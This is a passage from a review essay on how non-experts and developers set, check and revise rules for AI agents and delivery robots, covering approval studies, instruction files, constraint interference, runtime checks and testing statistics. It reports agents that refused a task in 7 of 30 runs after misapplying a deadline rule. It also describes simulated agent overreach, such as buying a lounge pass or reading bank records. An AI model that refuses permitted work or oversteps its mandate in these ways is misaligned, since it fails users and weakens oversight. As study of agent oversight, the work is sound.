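The agent may also apply a rule more widely than its writer intended. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied one person's rules for AI agents. One rule was to stop and ask before doing inessential work on tools when a deadline is close. In tests on copies of old files, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked imminent. They declined the task in 7 of 30 runs.

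An agent that follows a rule correctly may do its job worse as a result, even if the rule permits everything the agent would have done without it.

A rule written only in the agent's instructions depends on the model to recall and follow it. A permission is safer in this respect because separate software checks each action before it happens and can block it.

### Standing rules and the choice of "ask"

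A standing rule, such as "never spend money", allows or forbids a whole class of an agent's actions in advance. Yan tested whether standing rules protect people better than approving actions one at a time.

The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading bank transactions.

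One group approved or refused each action. In another, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

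| | Approving every action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

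Yan, the study's only author, at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited 19 of the standing-rules group's 35 members for that group alone. Without them, the gap between standing rules and approving every action is slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't seem to have caused it.

Participants could have blocked a whole class of actions in advance, but they chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114 and "allow" for 10. In total, the 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The agent asked permission for the other 199, and participants approved 133, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

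The higher approval rate accounts for the whole shortfall. If participants had approved 40% of the 199 requests, as people who saw every action did, about 80 actions would have run. Adding the 15 that "allow" rules let through gives about 95 of 245, so the group would have blocked 61%.

It is less clear why they approved so many. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the people who did receive requests may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the full explanation, because the 133 approvals are still 54% of all 245 overreach actions, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. The mix of requests doesn't obviously explain it either. Overreach made up 39% of the requests when people were asked to approve every action, 52% with standing rules and 70% with the model reviewer, and approval rates don't follow that order. Perhaps people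 who have set rules feel they've already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

Some approvals may have been sensible. One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Everyone with standing rules who received that request approved it, as did 88% of those who were asked to approve each action. The user hadn't asked for the call but might well have been glad of it. The money and the data were also imaginary, which gave people less reason to refuse. However, participants had answered questions about similar actions before the task. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a request for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

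Participants in all three groups reported high control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. A tool builder who relied on these ratings would miss the problem, as would one who relied on the Waterloo participants' ratings of their own specifications. Standing rules also didn't reliably save time. People using them spent 129 seconds on average, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for approving everything, and the uncertainty is larger than the difference.

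### Making standing rules settle something

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". Yan suggests that the interface show people, before they choose, which actions would trigger requests for permission and about how often. Replaying the agent's past actions under the draft rules would provide those numbers.

The tool could also show users when a stricter rule would not block any necessary action. In the simulated day, "never" would have blocked both unrequested reads of private data without affecting any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it for that category. Participants could not have known this when they set the rule. For spending, "never" would have blocked the wanted airport ride as well as the unwanted lounge pass. Neither "allow" nor "never" fits a category that mixes wanted and unwanted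 actions, so users need narrower categories. If the manager keeps approving messages to the same supplier, the tool could offer to allow messages to that supplier and keep asking about new recipients.

Software also has to assign each action to a category. Yan set the categories by hand for the study, but also built a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 labels each tool available to an agent from its name and description. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools it didn't cover. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

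The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these aren't error rates for everyday use. But when Yan had the program label ten difficult tools repeatedly, the action labels for five of them changed between runs. The manager's "never delete" rule could therefore cover different tools after the software relabels them, even if she hasn't changed the rule. The program also labels each tool rather than each use, so a $5 purchase and a $5,000 purchase made with the same tool get the same label.

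### Instruction files for coding agents

Most research on instructions that agents read as text comes from programming. Many software projects include a file, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding agents on how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. The results of two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on whether these files help.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 438 programming tasks with and without instruction files and checked the results with automated tests. Files written by language models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another, and files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The model-written files significantly raised the cost of running the agents, by 20% and 23%, and the developers'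 files raised it by up to 19%.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with such a file finished faster and wrote fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 438 bug fixes and new features | 124 changes of at most 100 lines |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | GPT-5.2-Codex |
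| Files | Written by models or developers | From projects' own repositories, selected for useful content |
| Success | No significant change | Not tested |
| Effort | More steps and higher cost | Median time down 29%, output tokens down 17%, no significant change in total tokens |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Output tokens, the text the agent writes, were only about 1% of all tokens in Lulla and colleagues' study. The rest was text the agent read, including the instruction file. An agent can therefore write less and finish sooner without using fewer tokens overall. Lulla and colleagues checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the code worked, so their study can't show whether the agent saved time by working better or by doing less.

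That doesn't explain everything, because Gloaguen and colleagues' agents followed their files and took more steps with a file than without one. When a file mentioned a particular installation tool, agents used the tool 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. This extra work may help less on a small change than on a large one, but Lulla and colleagues found the saving on smaller tasks, so task size alone doesn't explain why the results differ.

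The content of the file may matter more. Lulla and colleagues suspect that their files saved time by describing how the project was organised. Gloaguen and colleagues tested that idea by counting the steps before an agent first opened a file it needed to change, and found no meaningful improvement. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a more useful entry, a warning in one project's file that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 24% sooner. On a project whose tests ran quickly, Claude took longer with the file. The comparison covers only five tasks from the project with slow tests, but it shows how a file can save time when it contains a fact that the agent would otherwise learn only through slow trial and error.

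Khatri repeated the comparison on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and again found no detectable change in success rate. Claude passed 53% of attempts without the file and 56% with it, while GPT-5.5 passed 59% without it and 57% with it. With only 15 tasks for one model and 17 for the other, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because each had used agents from a different company, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested models from three companies.

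The developers who write these files know their project, can often tell whether the agent has done a good job, and can change the file if it hasn't. The manager has fewer ways to notice that an instruction is making her agent slower or more expensive, so there is little reason to expect a file to help her when such files don't clearly help developers. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project. By that advice, the manager would tell her agent not to order from a supplier she is in dispute with, but would leave out a description of the stockroom that it can look up.

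### Rules that should cost nothing

If the manager bans the robot from a corridor it never uses, she loses no time, because the planner still finds the best route. A language model doesn't search every possible answer, so it may miss a good one that her rules still permit.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this on 21 models. They collected the questions that a model answered correctly and derived from each answer five constraints that it already met, on length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then asked the same question again with the constraints added, so the model could have answered correctly and met every constraint by repeating its first answer.

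All the models got some of these questions wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, still answering 91% correctly on average across mathematics, questions that require combining several facts, and programming. GPT-4.1 mini still answered 76% correctly overall, but only 51% in programming. Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found both faulty reasoning and correct solutions that failed because of missing units, the wrong format or an unhandled case.

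The constraints didn't cause all of these losses. A model may have answered some questions correctly the first time by luck, and even a small change in wording can cause a mistake. Qi and colleagues tested this in mathematics by giving six models a longer version of each question with no constraints. The models then failed 2% to 7% of the questions they had previously got right. Adding constraints raised that failure rate by a further 3 to 8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the six, and its 3% loss in mathematics is no larger than the loss from rewording alone in some of them. The evidence that harmless constraints interfere with the task is therefore better for the smaller models than for the strongest one tested.

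With a language model, it's better to leave out an instruction about something the agent already does reliably, unless a mistake would be serious. Users often add such rules "just in case", assuming they can't hurt, which is true for a planner but not for a language model.

### Following many rules at once

If an agent obeys each of ten rules 95% of the time, and lapses on different rules are independent, it obeys all ten only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). With twenty rules, the figure is 36%.

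In practice, each added rule can also make the others harder to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models for short texts that met between one and twelve constraints, such as containing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. Programs checked the results. On average across the models, the share of constraints met when there were $k$ of them was close to

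$$0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

The models met a single constraint in 72% of attempts. When given eight, they met each one 41% of the time and all eight in only 5.7% of attempts. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all its constraints in more than half of attempts with up to six constraints, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

These percentages don't carry over to the manager's agent. Avoiding a letter throughout a text is difficult even on its own, and in the test every constraint applied to every text. Only a few of the manager's rules will usually apply at once, since her rule about refunds doesn't matter when the agent is booking a repair. As the number of constraints grew in the test, compliance fell most for those a model had to keep track of while writing, and held up well for simple yes-or-no requirements, such as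 including a given word. If agents' actions follow the same pattern, her agent will follow "keep this month's orders under $2,000" less reliably than "never order from this supplier", and the tool should keep the running total itself.

Asking the models to plan before writing made no difference. Letting them correct their own answers, or taking the best of five attempts, increased the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two.

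### Checking rules while the agent works

An agent can also read the right rule and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that real users had given to coding agents, such as telling them to delete temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models new tasks where the same preferences applied. Without any rules, the agents' work satisfied 32% of the 29 checks. It satisfied 55% when the agents could read the full list of rules, and 54% when they were given only the relevant ones. When software also checked their work against the relevant rules as they worked, the figure rose to 70%. Some agents repeated a rule in their own plans and then broke it.

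TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built on this finding, turns a user's correction into a rule with a stated scope, then tries to write a check for it. To test the check, one model invents cases that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers. The check goes into use only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every case. It can then block an action or send work back for revision. In tests with simulated users, agents using TellOnce with GPT-5.6 Sol broke preferences in 39% of checks on one set of tasks, compared with 82% for the best competing system, and did about as well on the tasks themselves. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, agents using TellOnce broke preferences in 69% of checks.

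Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests suggest the same thing, though with only three runs per condition. Without a check, agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 left outdated numbers in a set of documents in all three runs. With a check, the software rejected their first attempt and listed the errors, and the agents corrected them in both of the runs they completed. By contrast, a written rule about estimating how long a job would take had no visible effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which badly overestimated in two of three runs both with and without the rule.

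A check has its own false positives and false negatives. One check in that study searched for a dangerous command as a string of characters. It blocked a harmless edit that only quoted the command, and it would have missed the command itself if it had been written with an extra option.

Some rules are also much easier to check than others. Software can compare an email's recipient with a list, but checking "be polite to suppliers" takes another language model. If TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, it keeps the rule as guidance for the agent, and if the rule's meaning is unclear, it doesn't use the rule at all. A tool for non-experts should show whether each rule is enforced by software, kept as guidance or not used. Otherwise, the manager may think software is enforcing a rule that the agent has never seen.

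### Testing an agent with and without its rules

To show how a rule affects a language-model agent, the tool has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the rule, because comparing two routes on a map can't show this. The tool should then compare how often the agent succeeds, how much it costs to run and how often it does what the rule forbids. For a rule against deleting or buying things, the runs should use copies of the user's files and simulated accounts, because the agent without the rule may do what the user fears.

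Suppose the agent completes 40 of 50 tasks without the rules and 36 of 50 with them. That looks like a loss of 8 percentage points. But the margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{50}+\frac{0.72\times 0.28}{50}}\approx 0.17,$$

or 17 points. The rules might have cost the agent 25 points or gained it 9, so the test settles nothing. Four times as many tasks would halve the margin, and even 200 in each condition would leave it at just over 8 points. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference reliably takes about 120 to 200 tasks.

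Running the same tasks with and without the rules helps, because the tool can then analyze only the tasks where the outcome changed. In the best case, the agent completes 36 tasks in both conditions, four only without the rules, and none only with them. If the rules made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four changes went in the same direction. With six changes, that chance would be about 3%. Running 50 different tasks is better than running five tasks ten times each, because the results of the repeated runs would mostly reflect those five tasks.

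Cost is usually easier to measure than success, since every run produces an amount rather than a yes or no. Gloaguen and colleagues clearly showed that model-written files raised the cost, but could not tell from the same tasks whether the files changed the success rate. The manager can therefore learn from a small test that her instructions make the agent more expensive, long before she has enough runs to tell whether they make it worse. Such tests can be cheap for small jobs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

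The comparison can also show that a rule is no longer needed. The agent finished four of the five tasks in that experiment, and in three of those four the old mistake didn't occur even without the fix. The person's rules had grown from about 4,900 words to 15,100 in six weeks, with no signal when a newer model made a rule unnecessary. Tools should repeat the test when the model changes and keep a record of why each rule exists.

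A few clean runs are a poor reason to remove a safeguard, though. An agent that makes a mistake in 63% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing three runs without it. By the same calculation, even 50 clean runs don't rule out a failure rate of almost 6%. That rate may be tolerable for a rule about punctuation in letters, but not for one that stops the agent from deleting the manager's records.

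## Checking whether the feedback improved the rules or only changed them

Suppose X is an office where the staff want quiet and Y is a busy pedestrian area. The manager bans the robot from both, and her tool shows that a delivery will take 150 seconds. She lifts the ban on X, which cuts the delivery time to 85 seconds. Her rules may not be better, though, because the robot could now disturb the staff in X.

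She may have corrected a mistake, because she never meant to give up that much time for quiet. She may have formed a view on how to weigh quiet against delay only when the tool showed her the trade-off. Or the tool may have steered her by showing the delay in large figures and nothing about the people in X. In that case, another layout would have led her to different rules, and the faster deliveries reflect the designer's priorities rather than hers.

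### Correcting a mistake

The best evidence that people correct mistakes comes from showing them a conflict between a choice they made and a principle they had already accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with choices between lotteries. Participants first said which principles they would let determine their choices, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They accepted the principles about 85% of the time, but often broke them when they chose between actual lotteries. When shown each conflict, they could change the choice, drop the principle, do some of both or leave everything alone. They changed the choice to fit the principle in 47% of conflicts, dropped the principle in 13% and left everything alone in just over a third.

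People might agree with any rule an experimenter shows them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each principle, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants accepted these opposites only about 10% of the time.

Later studies found fewer mistakes. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and let participants revisit all their choices, not only the conflicting ones. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and the rest were mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found that people treated violations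 as mistakes for only two of the six principles, and suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated ones even when someone points them out.

A tool builder therefore can't assume that a revision is a correction, but can use the same method. Before showing any delays, the tool could ask the manager to complete a sentence such as "Apart from safety rules, my rules should add at most ... seconds to a delivery." Suppose she enters 60. With Y closed for safety, the ban on X adds 65 seconds, so the tool shows her the ban and the sentence together and lets her change either one or neither. If she lifts the ban, she has corrected it by a standard she set before she saw the delay.

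### Forming a preference while answering

The manager may not have had a settled view for the feedback to correct. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, also treat judgment and choice as constructive. Slovic writes that this is likely when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and that people then use shortcuts, such as ignoring what the options have in common. Few managers have had to weigh quiet in an office against a minute of a robot's time.

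People's criteria can also change as they judge a system's output. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the software chose the checks that best matched their marks. Two participants at first rejected any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria as they went along and also wanted to add new ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

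All nine were experienced developers, so the study can't show how often lay users do the same. It also can't show whether the two participants who changed "all" to "most" had realised that "all" was stricter than they intended, or had lowered their standard to what the model could do. The manager could make the same change. If the first ten routes she sees all cut across a corner of X, she may settle for "mostly out of X", even though she might have kept her rule if they had avoided X.

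A preference formed in this way may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, but the shifts had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

People's answers also change without any feedback. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on average. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people in the larger of the paper's two studies did so at most 1% of the time.

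A simple before-and-after comparison would show more inconsistency than those percentages suggest. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$). If a tool asked her about close calls before and after feedback, about a quarter of her answers would change even if the feedback had no effect.

If the manager had no earlier preference, we can't test the feedback by whether it brought her rules closer to one. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of such surveys should work like architects, helping to build a defensible answer, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one. For the manager's tool, an answer would be defensible if she gave it after seeing the consequences for everyone affected and would give it again the following week.

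### What the screen emphasises

Just displaying a number can change what people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed participants pairs of partial routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. All participants learned these values beforehand and answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?"

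The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Beside each partial route, one group of 39 saw how many points it had earned, a second group of 43 saw how many points it had lost compared with the best possible driving, and a control group of 42 saw no figure. The two figures can favour different routes, because a vehicle can pick up coins while driving away from its destination. Nobody told participants to use the figure, but the choices of each group that saw one fitted that figure better than the control group's choices did (p < 0.01 for both). The statistical test compared individual choices, and each person made 35 to 50 of them, so it may overstate the certainty.

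Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this influence useful because they want people's choices to match what the learning software assumes. They argue that the display changes how people express their values, not the values themselves. But the influence is a problem for someone evaluating the manager's tool. If the tool displays travel time, users will probably give travel time more weight, and a fall in travel time then shows little more than that they had seen the display.

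The form of the question also affects which option people appear to prefer. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. The attribute people consider most important tends to count for more when they choose than when they fill in a number.

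Besides offering the manager two routes, the tool could ask her to complete the sentence "I would keep the ban on X if it added no more than ... seconds." If she writes 20 but then picks the quiet route when it adds 65 seconds, there is no good reason to trust one answer over the other, and averaging them would only hide the conflict. The tool should show her both answers and let her decide.

### When the rule protects someone else

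So far the manager has been weighing things that matter to her. But if she opens Y to the robot, the pedestrians bear the risk. Her choices may show how much she cares about their safety, but not whether they would accept that risk.

Opening Y as well as X would cut a delivery from 85 seconds to 60, saving about 1.4 hours a day over 200 deliveries. It would also send the robot through the pedestrians 200 times a day, or 50,000 times in a year of 250 working days. If each crossing had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury in a year would be about 5%.

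The road safety experiment is also a warning here, because the casualties in it were people other than the participants. The share of participants favouring the programme that saved more lives depended heavily on how the researchers asked. If a tool learned the weight of the ban on Y from the manager's answers, the pedestrians' protection would likewise depend on how the tool asked its questions.

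This is a strong reason to lock some rules so that neither the learning software nor the manager alone can relax them. People seem to think of some requirements as non-negotiable. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study distinguished criteria that a system could sometimes fail from those it "must absolutely pass".

One objection is that users will lock everything. Market research gives some reason to expect this, since people readily call product features unacceptable and later choose products that have them. If the manager locks both bans, the delivery takes 150 seconds and the tool can't offer her anything faster.

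Locks should be reserved for rules where a mistake could seriously harm someone who gains nothing from relaxing the rule. Limiting the number of locks would be a poor solution, because a building with six dangerous places needs six locks. The tool could require the manager to say whom the rule protects and from what, and require the person responsible for safety to approve any request to add or remove a lock. It should also show the drawbacks of each lock.

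By that standard, the manager would lock Y but not X. The staff in X would lose some quiet, which matters to them but isn't dangerous, and she can ask whether they would mind. It is an open question whether having to give a reason would stop people from locking too much. Some unnecessary locks are tolerable, though, because the lost time shows up in the figures and someone can remove the lock later, while a missing lock may go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

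### How to test a feedback design

To find out whether the feedback works, a developer needs a control group that revises its rules without feedback. Herweg and colleagues note that people's choices tend to become more consistent when they simply reconsider them. Suppose the time ratio falls from 1.80 to 1.50 among people who get feedback, and from 1.80 to 1.65 among people who only get a second try. The feedback then accounts for half of the first group's improvement. The second Waterloo study had no control group, so nobody can make this calculation for it.

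More groups would help the developer detect steering. The developer could show one group the travel time in large type and another group the minutes the robot spends in X. If the two groups end up with very different rules, the layout is steering them. The developer could also include a few alternatives that have no advantages, such as a route that is slower than the current one and breaks a rule. Like Nielsen and Rehbeck's absurd principles, these would reveal people who accept whatever the tool proposes.

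As with replay, the final rules need testing on tasks that participants didn't see while revising. The tool could set aside 28 of the building's 56 trips at random for the test and use the other 28 during revision.

The test should use a measure that wasn't on the screen. For example, the participant could watch each test trip at real speed under the old rules and the new ones, without times or labels, and say which she prefers. She would then sit through the delay instead of reading a number. This method is also biased, because she experiences the wait but can't see the disturbance in X, so people who work in X should judge the same trips.

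Finally, the developer should repeat some of the questions about a week later, without showing participants their earlier answers. Both groups need to answer again, because some answers will change even without feedback. If people who had feedback return to their original rules more often than the control group does, part of the effect was temporary. Answers that last could still result from steering, because a participant may remember what she said or get used to her new rules.

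Confidence ratings can't replace these measurements. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, participants' unstable answers didn't feel like mistakes at the time. Participants were asked to confirm every choice, and they went back to change the repeated ones less than 2% of the time, but on the divisive pairs they departed from their own usual answers far more often than that.

Low ratings are hard to interpret too. Shankar and colleagues' participants rated how well the automatic checks matched their marks, and their answers ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7. When participants had low confidence, it was mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria, which better software might not have changed. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar warning about evaluations of AI explanations. Ratings are still worth collecting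 to find out whether people will put up with a tool, but they don't measure whether it improved the rules.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the manager replays her rules on 50 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

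$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 50 cases, the limit is 6%, so the rules could still go wrong up to 60 times in 1,000 actions.

| Cases without an error | The error rate could still be | Errors in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

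Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends it for samples above 30. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The manager needs to ask the same about her own checks, because a case counts as clean only if somebody checked it properly. If she glanced at 50 lists of removed comments and never looked at what the filter kept, she has no evidence about the comments it missed.

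The result is an upper limit and not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the method can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. The article also explains that researchers can apply the limit to subgroups, which is important for rules that behave differently at different times. If only 10 of the manager's 50 cases were at night, the error rate at night could still be as high as 26%. (For such a small group, she has to solve the equation exactly.)

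The calculation is valid only if the cases resemble those the system will handle and are independent of each other. Fifty replays of the same trip are closer to one case than to fifty. One error in 50 cases raises the limit from 6% to about 9%. If the manager then fixes the rule, she needs 50 new cases without an error before she can claim 6% again.

If the system is a route planner, she can avoid some of this work by having it plan all 56 possible trips under the conditions on the map. She then needs a sample only for things that vary, such as the load, the time of day and which corridors are blocked.

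This method cannot rule out rare but serious harms. To show that the robot injures someone in fewer than one in a million crossings of Y, she would need three million crossings without an injury, which would take 60 years at 50,000 a year. No realistic amount of replay can justify unlocking Y, so she would need other evidence, such as tests of the robot's brakes and sensors.

### A checking procedure for three rules

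Suppose the manager wants to use three rules: no entry to X, no entry to Y, and every delivery from the store room to the front desk within 100 seconds. She could check them in this order:

1. **Record what she expects.** For each rule, she writes down its purpose, whom it protects and how much time she thinks it will add. She guesses 10 seconds for the ban on X. She also writes that, apart from safety rules, her rules should add at most 60 seconds to a delivery.
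2. **Lock the rules that prevent serious harm.** The person responsible for safety locks the ban on Y. The ban on X stays open to change.
3. **Check that the system can still do its job.** The software plans each trip with all the rules and with none. It finds no route to the front desk that satisfies all three rules.
4. **Check which cases the rules cover.** She looks at trips that the bans would affect and at trips nearby that they wouldn't. If her zone for X also covers a public hallway, she redraws it now, before deciding how much time the ban is worth.
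5. **Compare the remedies.** With Y locked, she can lift the ban on X and get an 85-second delivery, or keep it and extend the deadline to 150 seconds. The tool shows the time and the number of trips through X with equal prominence. She asks the staff in X, who don't mind, and lifts the ban.
6. **Test the new rules on fresh cases.** She can tolerate the wrong route on 1% of trips, so she needs 300 trips that played no part in her revisions. At 200 deliveries a day, the log holds plenty. She draws them from several weeks, so that they include lunchtimes and late shifts, and judges them in groups with the same route and time of day.
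7. **Ask again a week later.** The tool repeats the choice about X, with the routes in a different order and without her earlier answer. If she now wants the ban back, the choice is probably a close one for her, and the preferences of the staff in X are a reasonable way to settle it.

She can stop revising when she finds no reason to change a rule in 300 fresh trips in a row and makes the same choice about X a week later. If she finds an error, she corrects the rule and draws 300 new trips. Requiring her to be sure she will never change her mind would be too strict, because Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely.

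Whoever approves the system should refuse to deploy it if the robot enters Y on even one test trip, or if any required trip has no route. They should also refuse if the rules could allow serious harm, the replay covers too few trips to rule it out, and nobody has other evidence that the risk is acceptable. Faster deliveries or a satisfied manager shouldn't change that decision.
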